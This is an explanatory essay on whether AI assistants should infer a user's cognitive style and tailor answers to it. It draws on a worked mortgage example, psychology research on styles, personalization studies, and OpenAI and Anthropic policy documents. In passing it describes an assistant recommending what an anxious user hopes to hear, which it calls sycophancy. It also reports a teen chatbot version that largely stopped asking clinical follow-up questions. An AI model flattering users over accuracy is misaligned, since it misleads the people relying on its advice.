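# Should AI assistants infer a user's cognitive style and tailor answers to it?

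## What it means to infer a cognitive style and tailor an answer to it

Personalization, in AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, means changing an answer to suit the person who asked for it. The user may request the change, for example by asking for shorter replies, or the assistant may base it on a guess about the user. The large language models behind these assistants can pick up hints about a person's age, education, mood or habits of thought from a few messages, and can adjust their replies without being asked. A model might also guess the user's cognitive style, a supposedly stable way of taking in and processing information that is distinct from ability. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether such styles are real enough to measure and whether teaching should be adapted to them. Similar questions now arise for language models, which can guess a user's style without giving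 a test.

### From a message to a changed answer

Suppose two people ask an assistant which mortgage to take. A fixed-rate loan keeps the interest rate set at signing. The rate on a variable-rate loan, which American lenders call adjustable-rate, moves with a market index, often after an introductory period at a lower rate. Colin writes one line, "$280,000 over 25 years, income $70,000, fixed at 5.1%, variable at 4.4%, which one?" Ruth has the same loan, income and quotes, but she writes four paragraphs. She says she is sleeping badly, her parents nearly lost their house when rates rose, and she keeps changing her mind.

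An assistant that tailors by style starts from cues. Colin's message is short and mostly numbers, while Ruth's is long and full of worry, so the assistant might guess that Colin is an analytical thinker and Ruth an intuitive one. It keeps the guess as a label, either in a written note or as a pattern in the model's internal activity, and changes its answers to fit. Colin gets a table with a verdict under it, and Ruth gets gentle paragraphs, quite possibly without figures.

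Working versions of this chain exist. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), an experiment with companion chatbots, describes software that analyzed function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, in a user's last five messages before each reply. The software used the results to build a profile of the user's style, then turned the profile into an instruction for the language model. If a user came across as informal and sociable, for instance, the instruction might be to sound casual and friendly. Participants did not know whether their chatbot was adaptive or kept a constant style.

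That software tracked how people write, which differs from how they think, but a measure of writing can be labelled as a measure of thinking. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), a study of how consistently language models classify users, includes average sentence length and Flesch-Kincaid readability scores in its "cognitive_style" category. Colin's one-line message would change both numbers regardless of how he was thinking.

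Researchers call what a system represents about its user a user model. According to Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, older dialogue systems extracted facts about the user and kept them in an external memory. Current language models also form a picture of the user in their internal representations, without being asked to. Ruth could read and correct a stored note describing her as anxious if the assistant showed it to her, but she can't inspect the model's internal activity. Researchers who want to do so have to train a classifier, known as a probe, to read it.

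### Tone, format, depth and substance

The label can change four layers of an answer, and the stakes differ a good deal between them. The first is tone, such as being brisk with Colin and reassuring with Ruth. The second is format, which covers length and arrangement, such as a table for him and paragraphs for her. Most of the nine dimensions of conversation style in *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark for how likable a model's replies are, concern tone or format, including directness, formality, preferred length and structure.

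Depth is how much the answer explains and how much it assumes the user already knows. The assistant could tell Ruth only that variable payments may rise. Or it could add that the variable loan starts at about $1,540 a month, compared with $1,650 for the fixed one, but would cost roughly $2,050 if its rate jumped by three percentage points soon after signing. The figures let her check whether she could afford the higher payment.

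The substance of an answer is what it recommends and the facts that support it. Economics offers some guidance on the substance of mortgage advice. In *Household Risk Management and Optimal Mortgage Choice*, Campbell and Cocco (2003) modelled a household with an uncertain income and limited ability to borrow. They found the variable loan generally attractive, but less so for a household that dislikes risk and has a large mortgage, an unsteady income, a high cost of default or little chance of moving. The fixed loan is also risky, because it becomes expensive in real terms if inflation turns out low and the borrower cannot refinance cheaply.

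Those inputs include risk aversion but not cognitive style. Ruth's case is hard because her worry might be evidence that a jump in payments would hurt her more than it would hurt Colin, in which case it should count towards the recommendation. It might also be evidence of a bad week. Recommending the fixed loan merely because she seems to hope for that answer would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy or candour. Colin has revealed nothing about risk, and his short sentences don't show whether his job is safe.

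Some content belongs in both answers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in *What is the difference between a fixed-rate and adjustable-rate mortgage (ARM) loan?*, tells borrowers to find out how high the payment can go, how soon it could rise, whether the rate has a cap, and whether they could still afford the maximum payment. An assistant that leaves this out for Ruth because numbers might upset her has changed the substance of its advice, even if the designer only meant to soften the tone. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026), a study of which language multilingual models reply in, makes a simpler distinction between a response's content and its linguistic form. Depth is hard to place in either category, because a shorter answer usually leaves something out.

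### What a cue could be evidence of

Specialists do not agree on what cognitive style is. Peterson, Rayner and Armstrong (2009), in *Researching the psychology of cognitive style and learning style*, surveyed 94 style researchers and then put candidate definitions to a vote. The most popular, which 66% of voters endorsed, describes cognitive style as a person's preferred way of perceiving, organising and analysing information, rooted in brain mechanisms, relatively stable and possibly innate. Only 15% accepted a definition of styles as closely linked to, or even identical with, personality traits. *Cognitive Style as Environmentally Sensitive Individual Differences in Cognition* proposes a more fluid definition, in which styles are patterns of adaptation that develop from innate predispositions and continue to change with the demands of the environment. A standard example of a difference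 in style is that some people break a problem into parts, while others look for the overall picture first.

Ability is how well someone thinks, such as whether Ruth can calculate her payment after a rate rise. Whether she would rather start with the formula or with an image of a bad month is, if anything, a matter of style.

A person's learning style is the mode of teaching, such as pictures, speech, text or practice, from which they supposedly learn best. People who call themselves visual learners, for example, are claiming to learn best from pictures. According to *Learning Styles* (2008), a review of the evidence, the usual tests ask people what sort of presentation they prefer. But someone can prefer diagrams and still learn more from text. Style researchers regard learning styles as more changeable than cognitive styles. When Peterson and colleagues surveyed them, 64% agreed that "true"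 cognitive styles are stable and unchangeable, while 33% agreed that learning styles are.

A personality type is a category that a person either belongs to or doesn't, such as one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs types. A trait is a characteristic that people have to different degrees. On extraversion, for example, most people fall near the middle and few at the extremes. Need for cognition is a trait, measured by questionnaire, that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It is directly relevant to how long an explanation someone will welcome.

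Unlike a passing state, all of these are meant to last. In *Personality*, an entry in a Johns Hopkins psychiatry guide, Bienvenu, Andrews and Edwin (2025) give the example of an even-tempered patient who becomes anxious during a heart attack without being a worrier by nature. Ruth may also be temporarily anxious, though less so, if her mortgage offer expires on Friday. Finally, prior knowledge is what a person already knows about the subject, such as what a rate cap is. The same person can know a lot about mortgages and nothing about medicine.

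Colin's short message is compatible with every one of these.

| What his brevity might reflect | What would then be true of Colin | What might suit him |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive style | He habitually reduces problems to quantities | Figures before discussion |
| Learning style | He learns better from tables than from prose | A table |
| Personality type | He belongs to a "thinking" category | Hard to say |
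| Trait | He is low in extraversion and brief with everyone | A plain tone |
| Ability | He finds reading and writing laborious | Simple wording |
| Prior knowledge | He knows how both loans work | No definitions |
| Preference | He likes short replies | A short reply |
| Passing state | He is typing on a phone in a queue | A short reply now, the rest later |

Some of these readings call for opposite answers. An expert wants the definitions left out, while someone who struggles with written English may need them in simple words. One question about rate caps would help tell the two apart, but no single question would establish the user's cognitive style. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026), which examines GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, favours systems that treat an inferred profile as an uncertain signal rather than a definitive trait, which seems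 like a minimum requirement.

### Explicit and implicit personalization

In explicit personalization, an assistant changes its answers because the user asked it to or chose a setting. If Colin asks for an answer in under a hundred words, the assistant doesn't need to infer how he thinks. Implicit personalization relies on cues that the user did not offer as instructions. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a model inferring a user's background from such cues and tailoring the response to that inference.

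Usage of "explicit" varies, though. *User Persona Identification and New Service Adaptation Recommendation* (2023) applies it to any system that works from a supplied profile, including details such as gender and expertise. This blurs a useful distinction between stating a fact and asking for answers tailored to it. Ruth can state that she is a nurse without asking for nursing metaphors, and an assistant that supplies them has drawn an inference from a fact she gave for some other reason. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the effects of personalization over time, calls adjustment based on a model's own inferences "second-order personalising". The study's system prompts told the model to use what it had about each participant and not to speculate further, so its results do not cover second-order personalising.

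Guesses about a user can be wrong. Neplenbroek and colleagues show a conversation in which a man talks about clothing design and Google's Gemma 2 model infers that he is a woman.

Even when an assistant's guess about a user is sound, it tends to adapt less than if it had been told. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compares models that were given a user's personality trait with models that had to infer it from the conversation. Judges scored how much each system adapted to the user, and inference recovered about 40% of the gain from knowing the trait. The models mostly mirrored open emotion and energy, and seldom adjusted to quieter users. If that holds for mortgage advice, Ruth would get a good deal of tailoring and Colin very little. The score measures only adaptation, so a high score doesn't show that users got better help.

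### Reliability, validity and the size of an effect

A measure is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated, and valid to the degree that it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose Colin always writes from his phone, and the assistant labels him analytical every time because his messages are short. The label is perfectly reliable, but it is invalid if his messages are short because he types with one thumb. An unreliable measure of a stable trait, however, cannot be valid. If Ruth is labeled intuitive on Monday and analytical on Wednesday, the measure cannot be a good guide to anything stable about her.

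Studies of styles and tailoring mostly report their results as one of three effect sizes. The correlation, r, measures how closely two things go together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. Height and weight correlate at 0.44 among US adults, while taking an antihistamine and getting relief from a runny nose correlate at 0.11 (Funder and Ozer, *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, 2019). Researchers often square r to get a share of variance, so an r of 0.5 becomes 25% (Dick, Comer and colleagues, *Meaningful Associations Redux*, 2025). Funder and Ozer object that squaring distorts comparisons. In a game that pays a nickel if one coin lands heads and a dime if another does, the dime matters twice as much. Its correlation with the payout (0.89) is also twice the nickel's (0.45), but squaring the correlations makes the dime look four times as important.

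The second measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individuals spread around the average. If tailored explanations raised scores on a mortgage quiz by a d of 0.25, a randomly chosen person with a tailored explanation would beat a randomly chosen person without one 57% of the time, compared with 50% if tailoring had no effect. The conversion from d to a percentage comes from *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022).

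Small samples tend to inflate d, and g corrects for this. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) calculates g by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the number of people in both groups together. With two groups of ten, a d of 0.50 becomes a g of 0.48, and with two groups of a hundred the correction is negligible. Textbooks often label a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens regards these cut-offs as arbitrary, since an effect of 0.1 would matter greatly if it reliably lowered the suicide rate.

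A respectable effect size is not enough to justify tailoring by style. If worked figures help everyone by the same amount, the assistant should give them to everyone without guessing their styles. The matching hypothesis is the claim that people do better when instruction or explanation fits their style. It specifically predicts a crossover interaction, in which people like Colin do best with the table and people like Ruth do best with the prose.

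### Three answers

There are three main answers to whether an assistant should do any of this. The first is that it should infer a style and adapt to it, so that Colin gets his table and Ruth her paragraphs without having to ask. The second is that it should adapt only to what a person knows and asks for. It would explain rate caps to whichever of them had not met the term and shorten the reply on request, but it would not tailor the answer to how they think. The third is that the user should decide, through a setting or a choice between versions of the answer. All three allow a shorter reply to someone who asks for one. They differ on whether an unstated guess about how Colin thinks is good enough to act on, and on who gets to correct it.

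## The case for inferring the user's style and adapting to it

The strongest case for inferring a user's style combines five premises: no answer is neutral, people often can't say what would help them, good teachers and doctors adapt to the person in front of them, models infer things about the user anyway, and even a small gain is worth having if it reaches very many people and takes few resources. Each premise has some merit, but most support adaptation in general more strongly than adaptation to a cognitive style.

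### No answer is neutral

Sending Colin and Ruth the same six paragraphs about mortgages would still be a choice, and it would suit some readers better than others. An assistant's defaults come partly from training in which people rate a model's answers, and a few raters can supply much of the data. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) notes that five contractors supplied half the data for one OpenAI project, and about 20 workers supplied 80% for one at Anthropic. It describes the result as a "haphazard and chaotic" tailoring of models to unrepresentative workers, and calls this implicit personalisation, although the model is adapting to the raters rather than the user. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) compares a shared default to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build best.

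But a badly fitting default doesn't show that people differ in cognitive style. Ruth may dislike the six paragraphs because they never mention how high her payment could go. That omission is just as bad for Colin, so a better default would help them both. Defenders of inference can reply that no single combination of length, order and level of detail is best for everyone. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which facts about a person should decide the combination.

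### People cannot always say what would help them

Ruth may not know that a table of possible payments would calm her more than reassurance, because nobody has ever shown her one. Even if she knows, explaining it takes effort. Kirk and colleagues expect this burden to be lower when a system learns from signals such as the user's replies than when it asks for explicit feedback. They also worry that minority communities would have to do more of the explaining, since the defaults may fit them worst. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that sophisticated personalization may mainly benefit people who are good with technology. An assistant that inferred what people needed could help those who never open the settings menu.

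But if Ruth can't tell what would help her, it isn't obvious how the assistant could. Its evidence is mostly what she writes and how she reacts, and people can react warmly to an explanation that taught them nothing. Kirk and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that personalization leads to outcomes users would endorse on reflection, particularly when it relies on implicit signals.

The assistant could check what Ruth understood instead of how she reacted. After explaining rate caps, it could ask her to work out her highest possible payment, and try a different explanation if she got it wrong. This is a good reply, but it makes the guess about her style less important, because the assistant could act on a wrong answer without any theory of how she thinks.

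### Good teachers and doctors read the person in front of them

Teachers and doctors often adapt to people without first asking about their preferences. A teacher tries another example when a student looks confused, and a doctor slows down when a patient looks frightened. People value this in professionals, so it may seem odd to object when an AI assistant does the same.

But confusion and fright are passing states, and professionals also ask questions. Common Sense Media's safety assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes an assistant that largely stopped asking them. Testers sent ChatGPT the same mental health prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis referral. Before the launch, virtually all replies to those prompts contained a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint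 right then. Afterwards, 13% did. The assessors objected that clinicians ask such questions because the answers change their view of the danger. The teen version may not be the cause, since the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds.

Guessing what a person is like and asking them questions can work together, since a doctor's guess about a patient helps the doctor decide what to ask. An assistant that suspected Ruth was avoiding the numbers could ask whether she wanted to see the worst case in figures, and Ruth would still decide what she got.

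### Models form a picture of the user anyway

Language models represent features of their users internally without being asked to, as Neplenbroek and colleagues describe. If those representations already affect answers, a designer who ignores them leaves the effects to chance. Engineers can test a deliberately built profile for errors and decide what it may influence.

Still, the fact that a model makes a guess is not a reason to use it. An employer who can't help noticing an applicant's accent should try to keep it out of the decision. A deliberate profile may also do more harm than a stray guess, because a label stored when Ruth asks about her mortgage can affect the answers she later gets about her health. Kirk and colleagues consider profiling and invasions of privacy more likely when a system learns traits implicitly.

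Designers may not be able to entirely remove the influence of these guesses, but users can correct a label they can see. This is a good reason to measure what models assume about people and disclose it, but it isn't a reason for assistants to tailor their answers more heavily to those assumptions.

### A small gain for very many people

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users by OpenAI's count. If better-fitting answers saved each of them ten seconds a week, the total would be about 2.8 million hours a week. The model has to write an answer anyway, so tailoring it could take little extra computation.

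Scale multiplies the losses from wrong guesses as well as the gains from correct ones. Suppose a correct guess about style saves the user ten seconds compared with the standard answer, while a wrong one wastes thirty because the user has to ask again. If the assistant guesses correctly with probability p, the average saving is 10p − 30(1 − p) seconds, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. More generally, if a correct guess gains g and a wrong one loses l, tailoring helps on average only when accuracy is above l/(g + l). The assistant could raise its accuracy by tailoring only when it is confident and giving the standard answer otherwise, provided that its confident guesses are more often correct.

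The case for adapting also depends on whether tailoring helps users. *Tailored to you*, a trial by Google DeepMind, followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. For one group, the model had a profile based on a survey that included need for cognition, with scores turned into phrases such as "likes mental challenges". For another, it had summaries of earlier conversations, and a control group got no personalization. People in the survey group noticed the tailoring (d = 0.79 compared with the control group), but neither personalized group rated the model as more competent or useful than the control group did.

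After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to take the model's advice (d = 0.41 for the survey group and 0.35 for the memory group). The memory group's result is odd because its model had no earlier conversations to remember on the first day. The researchers suggest that the instructions to personalize, which both groups' models received, may explain the difference. The survey group's willingness to take advice later rose faster than the control group's, narrowing the gap.

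A defender of tailoring could reply that the researchers planned the trial to detect effects of about 0.30, and that a much smaller benefit would still be worthwhile. With a d of 0.05, someone given a tailored answer would do better than someone without one about 51% of the time. The trial can't rule out a benefit of that size, but it gives no reason to expect one. It also can't isolate the effect of need for cognition, because the profiles mixed it with hobbies, life events and much else.

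### The benefits that Kirk and colleagues list

Saving time is only one possible benefit. The 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues, which covers every kind of personalization, starts with how a language model produces text. The model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the words so far, written p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎). Under personalized alignment, the probability also depends on information about the user, Uᵢ, and is written p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ). That information could be a stated preference, a budget or a guess about cognitive style.

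The paper lists nine benefits alongside nine risks because the same feature can produce both. For example, a model that is especially useful may also make people dependent on it.

| Benefit | What it means | Risk beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Users find information or finish tasks with fewer prompts | Effort of giving feedback |
| Usefulness | Answers fit the user's preferences and knowledge | Dependency |
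| Respect for values | Answers adapt to different ethical beliefs and ideologies | Bias reinforcement |
| User autonomy | Users have more choice and control over the model | Essentialism and profiling |
| Empathy and companionship | Users feel a stronger emotional connection | Anthropomorphism |
| Inclusion and accessibility | Models serve disabled people and speakers of neglected dialects better | Unequal access |
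| Diversity and representation | No single set of values dominates | Polarisation |
| Democratisation and participation | More kinds of people shape how models behave | Malicious use |
| Labour productivity | People work more effectively | Job displacement |

Kirk and colleagues treat these as possibilities and do not rank them by probability or severity. Bertie Vidgen, a co-author, said in an Oxford Internet Institute announcement that personalized models feel like an obvious win, but that this is true "only up to a point".

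Inference most directly improves efficiency, because a model that guesses correctly needs fewer instructions. But most of the paper's examples of usefulness are facts that a user could supply, such as a student's current knowledge, a patient's medical history or an investor's risk tolerance. Preferences about length, complexity and tone are closer to style, but users can state those too. Autonomy comes from giving users more control, and an assistant doesn't give Ruth more control by labeling her as intuitive without telling her.

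### Learning systems built on style inventories

Developers of educational software have built on this view since long before ChatGPT. Many of their systems start with a questionnaire that assigns each student a learning style. VARK classifies students by whether they prefer visual, auditory, read/write or kinesthetic (hands-on) material. The Felder-Silverman model uses four contrasts: active or reflective, sensing or intuitive, visual or verbal, and sequential or global. The software then selects material to match, perhaps a flowchart for a visual learner or a chapter summary for a global one. Some systems use machine learning to predict the style.

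Kucharski, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Learning Mechanisms for Learning Management Systems*, screened 3,370 papers published between 2003 and 2023 and examined 61 ways of adding adaptation to the platforms that deliver course material. They present adaptation as a remedy for one-size-fits-all teaching, and list learning style, prior knowledge and interests among the things a system can adapt to. Their conclusions are mainly about engineering. The systems rarely use existing data, process it in only a few ways, and seldom let the people expected to provide the systems change how they work. A teacher who distrusted learning styles might therefore be unable to make such a system adapt to prior knowledge instead. The review describes what developers have built, which is not evidence that learning styles are a sound basis for adaptation.

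*Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models* (Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda, 2026), a review of 41 studies, claims that aligning teaching with learning styles improves outcomes and engagement. It argues that older systems could only match students to ready-made content, whereas generative AI can produce a diagram, a narrated explanation or a simulation on demand. It pairs each style with a tool, suggesting image generators for visual learners and text-to-speech for auditory ones.

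The evidence for these pairings is thin. The Felder-Silverman pairings rest on two studies, and those for the Honey and Mumford model, which divides learners into activists, reflectors, theorists and pragmatists, rest on one. The review's tables of existing systems list each study's contribution and technology, but not how much students gained. Nawarathne and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that learning styles lack robust evidence and caution against treating styles as fixed traits. They would rather offer the same content in several formats and let students select what works for them. This is sensible, but a system that lets students choose has little need to infer their style.

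### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already estimates its users' ages to protect minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is active and what age they have given. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT also moves the user to the teen version, which has break reminders and a study mode that guides students through problems.

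This is implicit personalization, since nobody chooses when to log on in order to get different answers. As with an inferred style, the system can be wrong in either direction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that it labelled some adults as teenagers. Common Sense Media found the opposite error on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the teen protections never came on. This mismatch between replies and safeguards illustrates the worry about accidental user models, though a week's test on a few accounts can't show how often the system misses real teenagers.

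Unlike style, age has a correct answer that someone can check. An adult can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company, and OpenAI then stops predicting their age, but no document could prove that Colin is an analytical thinker. Teenagers may also have a reason to lie about their age, so asking them isn't enough, whereas Colin has no reason to lie about wanting a table.

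The two cases also differ in what the system should do when its inference is uncertain. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to using the under-18 version when a user's age is uncertain, which makes sense if exposing a child to harmful material is worse than restricting an adult for a while. Cognitive style has no equivalent default, since leaving out figures is not the safer choice when the assistant can't tell whether Ruth wants them.

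Even when an assistant labels a user correctly, its answer may not suit them. Common Sense Media compared replies to the same mental health prompts on teenagers' accounts before and after the launch. The later replies were about half as long, but their reading level had risen from roughly eighth grade to tenth. The testers also detected no meaningful difference in language or complexity between answers to accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

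## The case for adapting to what a person knows and asks, but not to a type

The second view is that an assistant should adapt to what a conversation shows about a person's knowledge, goals, access needs and preferences, without inferring what kind of mind they have. If Ruth mentions that she might sell the house in four years, the assistant compares the loans over four years. If Colin says he uses a screen reader, it may replace the table with sentences, since tables can be tedious to listen to. The assistant can do both without deciding whether Ruth or Colin is an analytical thinker.

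Someone who holds this view can accept that people think differently but object to acting on a guess that neither the assistant nor the user can check. Ruth will notice if the assistant explains rate caps she already understands, and she can tell it so. But if it leaves out the figures because it has labelled her intuitive, she may never learn that they exist.

This view allows some adaptation that the user hasn't requested. A borrower who writes that her "2/2/5 ARM resets in March" evidently knows the jargon, since 2/2/5 is lenders' shorthand for the limits on the first rate rise, each later rise and the total. The assistant can skip the definitions without asking her. This is implicit personalization, but it relies on the knowledge of mortgages she shows in her message, whereas assigning her a cognitive style means inferring something much more general from that message.

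### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. In the version of October 27, 2025, guidelines ranked lowest, and a model could set them aside because of contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history. User-level defaults ranked one step higher, and only explicit instructions could override them. The default professional tone was a guideline, so a user could change it just by writing casually. The rule that the facts in an answer should not vary with the phrasing of the question was a user-level default. The assistant could therefore respond to Ruth's anxious paragraphs by telling her more gently how high her payment might go, but it had to give her the same figure.

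OpenAI also said that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, personalization should never override anything ranked above a guideline. The document's examples show how OpenAI applied these rules to particular cues.

| Cue | What the model should do | What would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens with "yooooooooo" | Reply just as casually | Reply formally |
| The user asks who is on "the giants", and a stored memory shows that they support San Francisco's baseball team | Give that team's roster | Assume the same team without any such memory |
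| The user appears on video in traditional dress and asks for dinner recipes | Ask about preferred cuisines or ingredients | Suggest recipes from the culture that the clothes bring to mind |
| The user asks about Mount Everest in a voice conversation | Answer in the same voice as before | Switch to a Nepalese accent |

The recipe example is the closest to inferring cognitive style. It involves drawing an uninvited conclusion about a person from their clothes, based on an association that might well hold on average. OpenAI called the guess "presumptuous and potentially offensive". But the rule against it was only a guideline, so the user's history could override it. An assistant that remembered several requests for Gujarati dishes could reasonably suggest another, because it would have evidence about the person's cooking.

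Facts and presentation are harder to separate than the ranking suggests. In one pair of examples, a user who has mentioned living in the United States asks whether all lives matter. The model answers yes and adds that people who reject the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase. When someone asks the same question in Korean, the model just answers yes. Both answers are accurate, but the first contains more information, and who gets it depends on the model's guess about what is relevant to them. In the same way, the assistant could leave out the warning about Ruth's maximum payment without telling her anything false.

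OpenAI has since revised the document several times, most recently on October 29, 2026. The new version has a subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules to let style follow users' preferences more closely, as KIberblick's *OpenAI​s Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two texts similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. The recipe example has the same weakness, since hardly anyone would defend guessing what someone wants for dinner from their outfit. It is much less obvious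 what an assistant should conclude from Ruth's worry, which might be relevant to how much risk she can bear.

OpenAI's models already adjust their tone. The *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a January 2026 change meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant better at adapting its tone to the context. Users could still choose a base style from a menu and adjust settings for warmth and emoji.

Anthropic relies less on specific rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains that the company usually wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct any relevant rule itself, and most of the document sets out factors and priorities for Claude to weigh. This should help with cues that no rule-writer anticipated, such as a new kind of data from a wearable device. The drawback is that outsiders have fewer specific rules to test a model against. Anyone can test whether a model suggests recipes based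 on clothing, but it is harder to show that a model weighed a long list of considerations badly.

### Why knowledge can reverse what helps

People with different amounts of knowledge need different help. Guidance that helps novices can stop helping, or even get in the way, once they know the subject, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

Suppose a course teaches borrowers to calculate the highest payment on a variable loan. The loan is Colin's, $280,000 over 25 years at 4.4%, and a cap stops the rate from rising by more than two percentage points. One group of students studies a worked solution, while another gets only the problem. The worked solution goes as follows:

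1. Add the cap to the starting rate, which gives 6.4% a year.
2. Divide by 12 to get the monthly rate, r = 0.00533.
3. Multiply 25 years by 12 to get the number of payments, n = 300.
4. Calculate the payment as 280,000 × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), which is about $1,870 if the rate rises straight after signing.

A novice who gets only the problem has to work out which rate to use, realize that an annual rate must be converted to a monthly one, find the formula and keep the goal in mind. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few unfamiliar items. The novice may use all of it searching for the next step, and can stumble on the right answer without learning the method. The worked solution removes the search, so the novice can think about why each step follows from the one before.

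A loan officer who takes the same course already knows these steps as a single procedure, which she can recall from long-term memory using very little working memory. If she has to study the worked solution, she must compare each line with what she would have done anyway, which leaves less attention and time for practising harder problems. If this extra work is demanding enough, she learns less than she would have by solving the problem herself. Otherwise, the solution merely stops helping her, and the only reason to leave it out is to save time.

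A full reversal is a crossover interaction. The matching hypothesis predicts this pattern for styles, but studies of learning styles have mostly failed to find it. Knowledge also differs from a supposed style because teaching is meant to change it. A course can start with complete solutions, then leave out the last step, then more steps, until students are working alone. A teacher who considers a student a visual learner has no comparable reason to stop using pictures.

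The expertise reversal effect is about learning, however, and people often come to an assistant for an answer. Ruth may only want to know that her payment could reach $1,870 under such a cap, not how to repeat the calculation next year. A worked solution might still help her check the number, but the effect doesn't determine whether the assistant should include one, because that depends on her goal as well as her knowledge.

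The effect also doesn't justify a simple rule that novices need long explanations and experts need short ones. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would rule out the most possible locations. One group learned from examples alone, another also got explanations generated by language models, and a third got concise explanations written by experts. They then tested everyone on circuits and on two related puzzles, finding a blockage in a water system and finding a number in an ordered list.

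The concise explanations helped people who had started out performing better, whereas a naive reading of the expertise reversal effect would predict that explanations help weaker starters most. The generated explanations gave no advantage over learning from examples alone, even though language models used as judges had rated that kind of explanation highly. Ai and colleagues suspect that an explanation's usefulness depends on its complexity relative to the difficulty of the task. On a hard enough task, even a short explanation may require knowledge a beginner lacks, and a longer one may be even more work to follow. Their results are exploratory, but they are a reason to distrust an assistant that responds to every sign of inexperience by writing more.

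### Learning preferences from choices

Two people who know the same amount about mortgages may still want different answers, and neither may be able to describe the difference. An assistant can learn such preferences by showing a person two answers and recording which one they choose, without needing a theory of why they chose it.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built a system of this kind for tutoring. It can answer each question in any of six ways, including a rigorous proof, a worked example, an analogy and a concise cheat-sheet. A student asks 24 questions, and for each one the system shows two answers and the student picks one. The system assumes that each answer has some value to the student, called its utility, and that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

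1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B))),

where u_A and u_B are the two utilities and β describes how consistently people choose the better answer. If the answers are equally good, the probability is 50%. If A is better by 0.25 and β is 4, the probability is 73%. A single choice is therefore weak evidence, but a series of choices can show which utilities fit best.

The system models each student with seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each way of answering in general. The seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow another model's rating of which approach suits the question. This last number lets the system favour a proof when a student asks for a definition and numbered steps when the same student asks for a calculation, which a label such as "visual learner" would not allow.

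Because 24 choices are not many, the system starts each new student with a guess based on patterns in earlier students' completed sessions, then revises the guess after every choice. On three groups of students not used in designing it, the system removed between 44% and 48% of the avoidable loss from showing pairs of answers at random. This was a little over half of what a similar method could have achieved if it had known each student's preferences in advance.

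A language model simulated all of those students, using a written profile of each one to pick the answer that the student would supposedly prefer. Two of the researchers made the same judgement for 204 pairs. The model agreed with them on 74% and 73% of the pairs, and they agreed with each other on 70%. The model was about as good as the researchers at guessing a fictional student's preferences, but this doesn't show how well the method would work with real students.

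A system that learns from earlier students also ends up sorting new ones into something like types. If earlier students fall into a group that likes proofs and a group that likes analogies, a new student's first few choices will shift the system towards treating them as a member of one group. This is milder than storing the label "intuitive", because the groups have no psychological names and the system can revise its guess after the next choice. But an unusual student could still get answers that suited someone else for several questions.

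Choices also don't show what helps, since Ruth may pick whichever of two answers about her mortgage is more reassuring. People are good judges of what they like, so this method works better for tone and format than for depth or substance.

It is also hard to tell whether a system has learned an individual's preferences or is relying on stereotypes. If a model is biased toward giving enthusiastic people enthusiastic answers, and a simulated enthusiastic user is built to prefer them, the model will appear to have learned that user's preferences. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) introduces a benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, that makes such stereotypes useless. Each simulated user has a writing style, such as enthusiastic or dry, which the benchmark links to a preference at random, so enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next.

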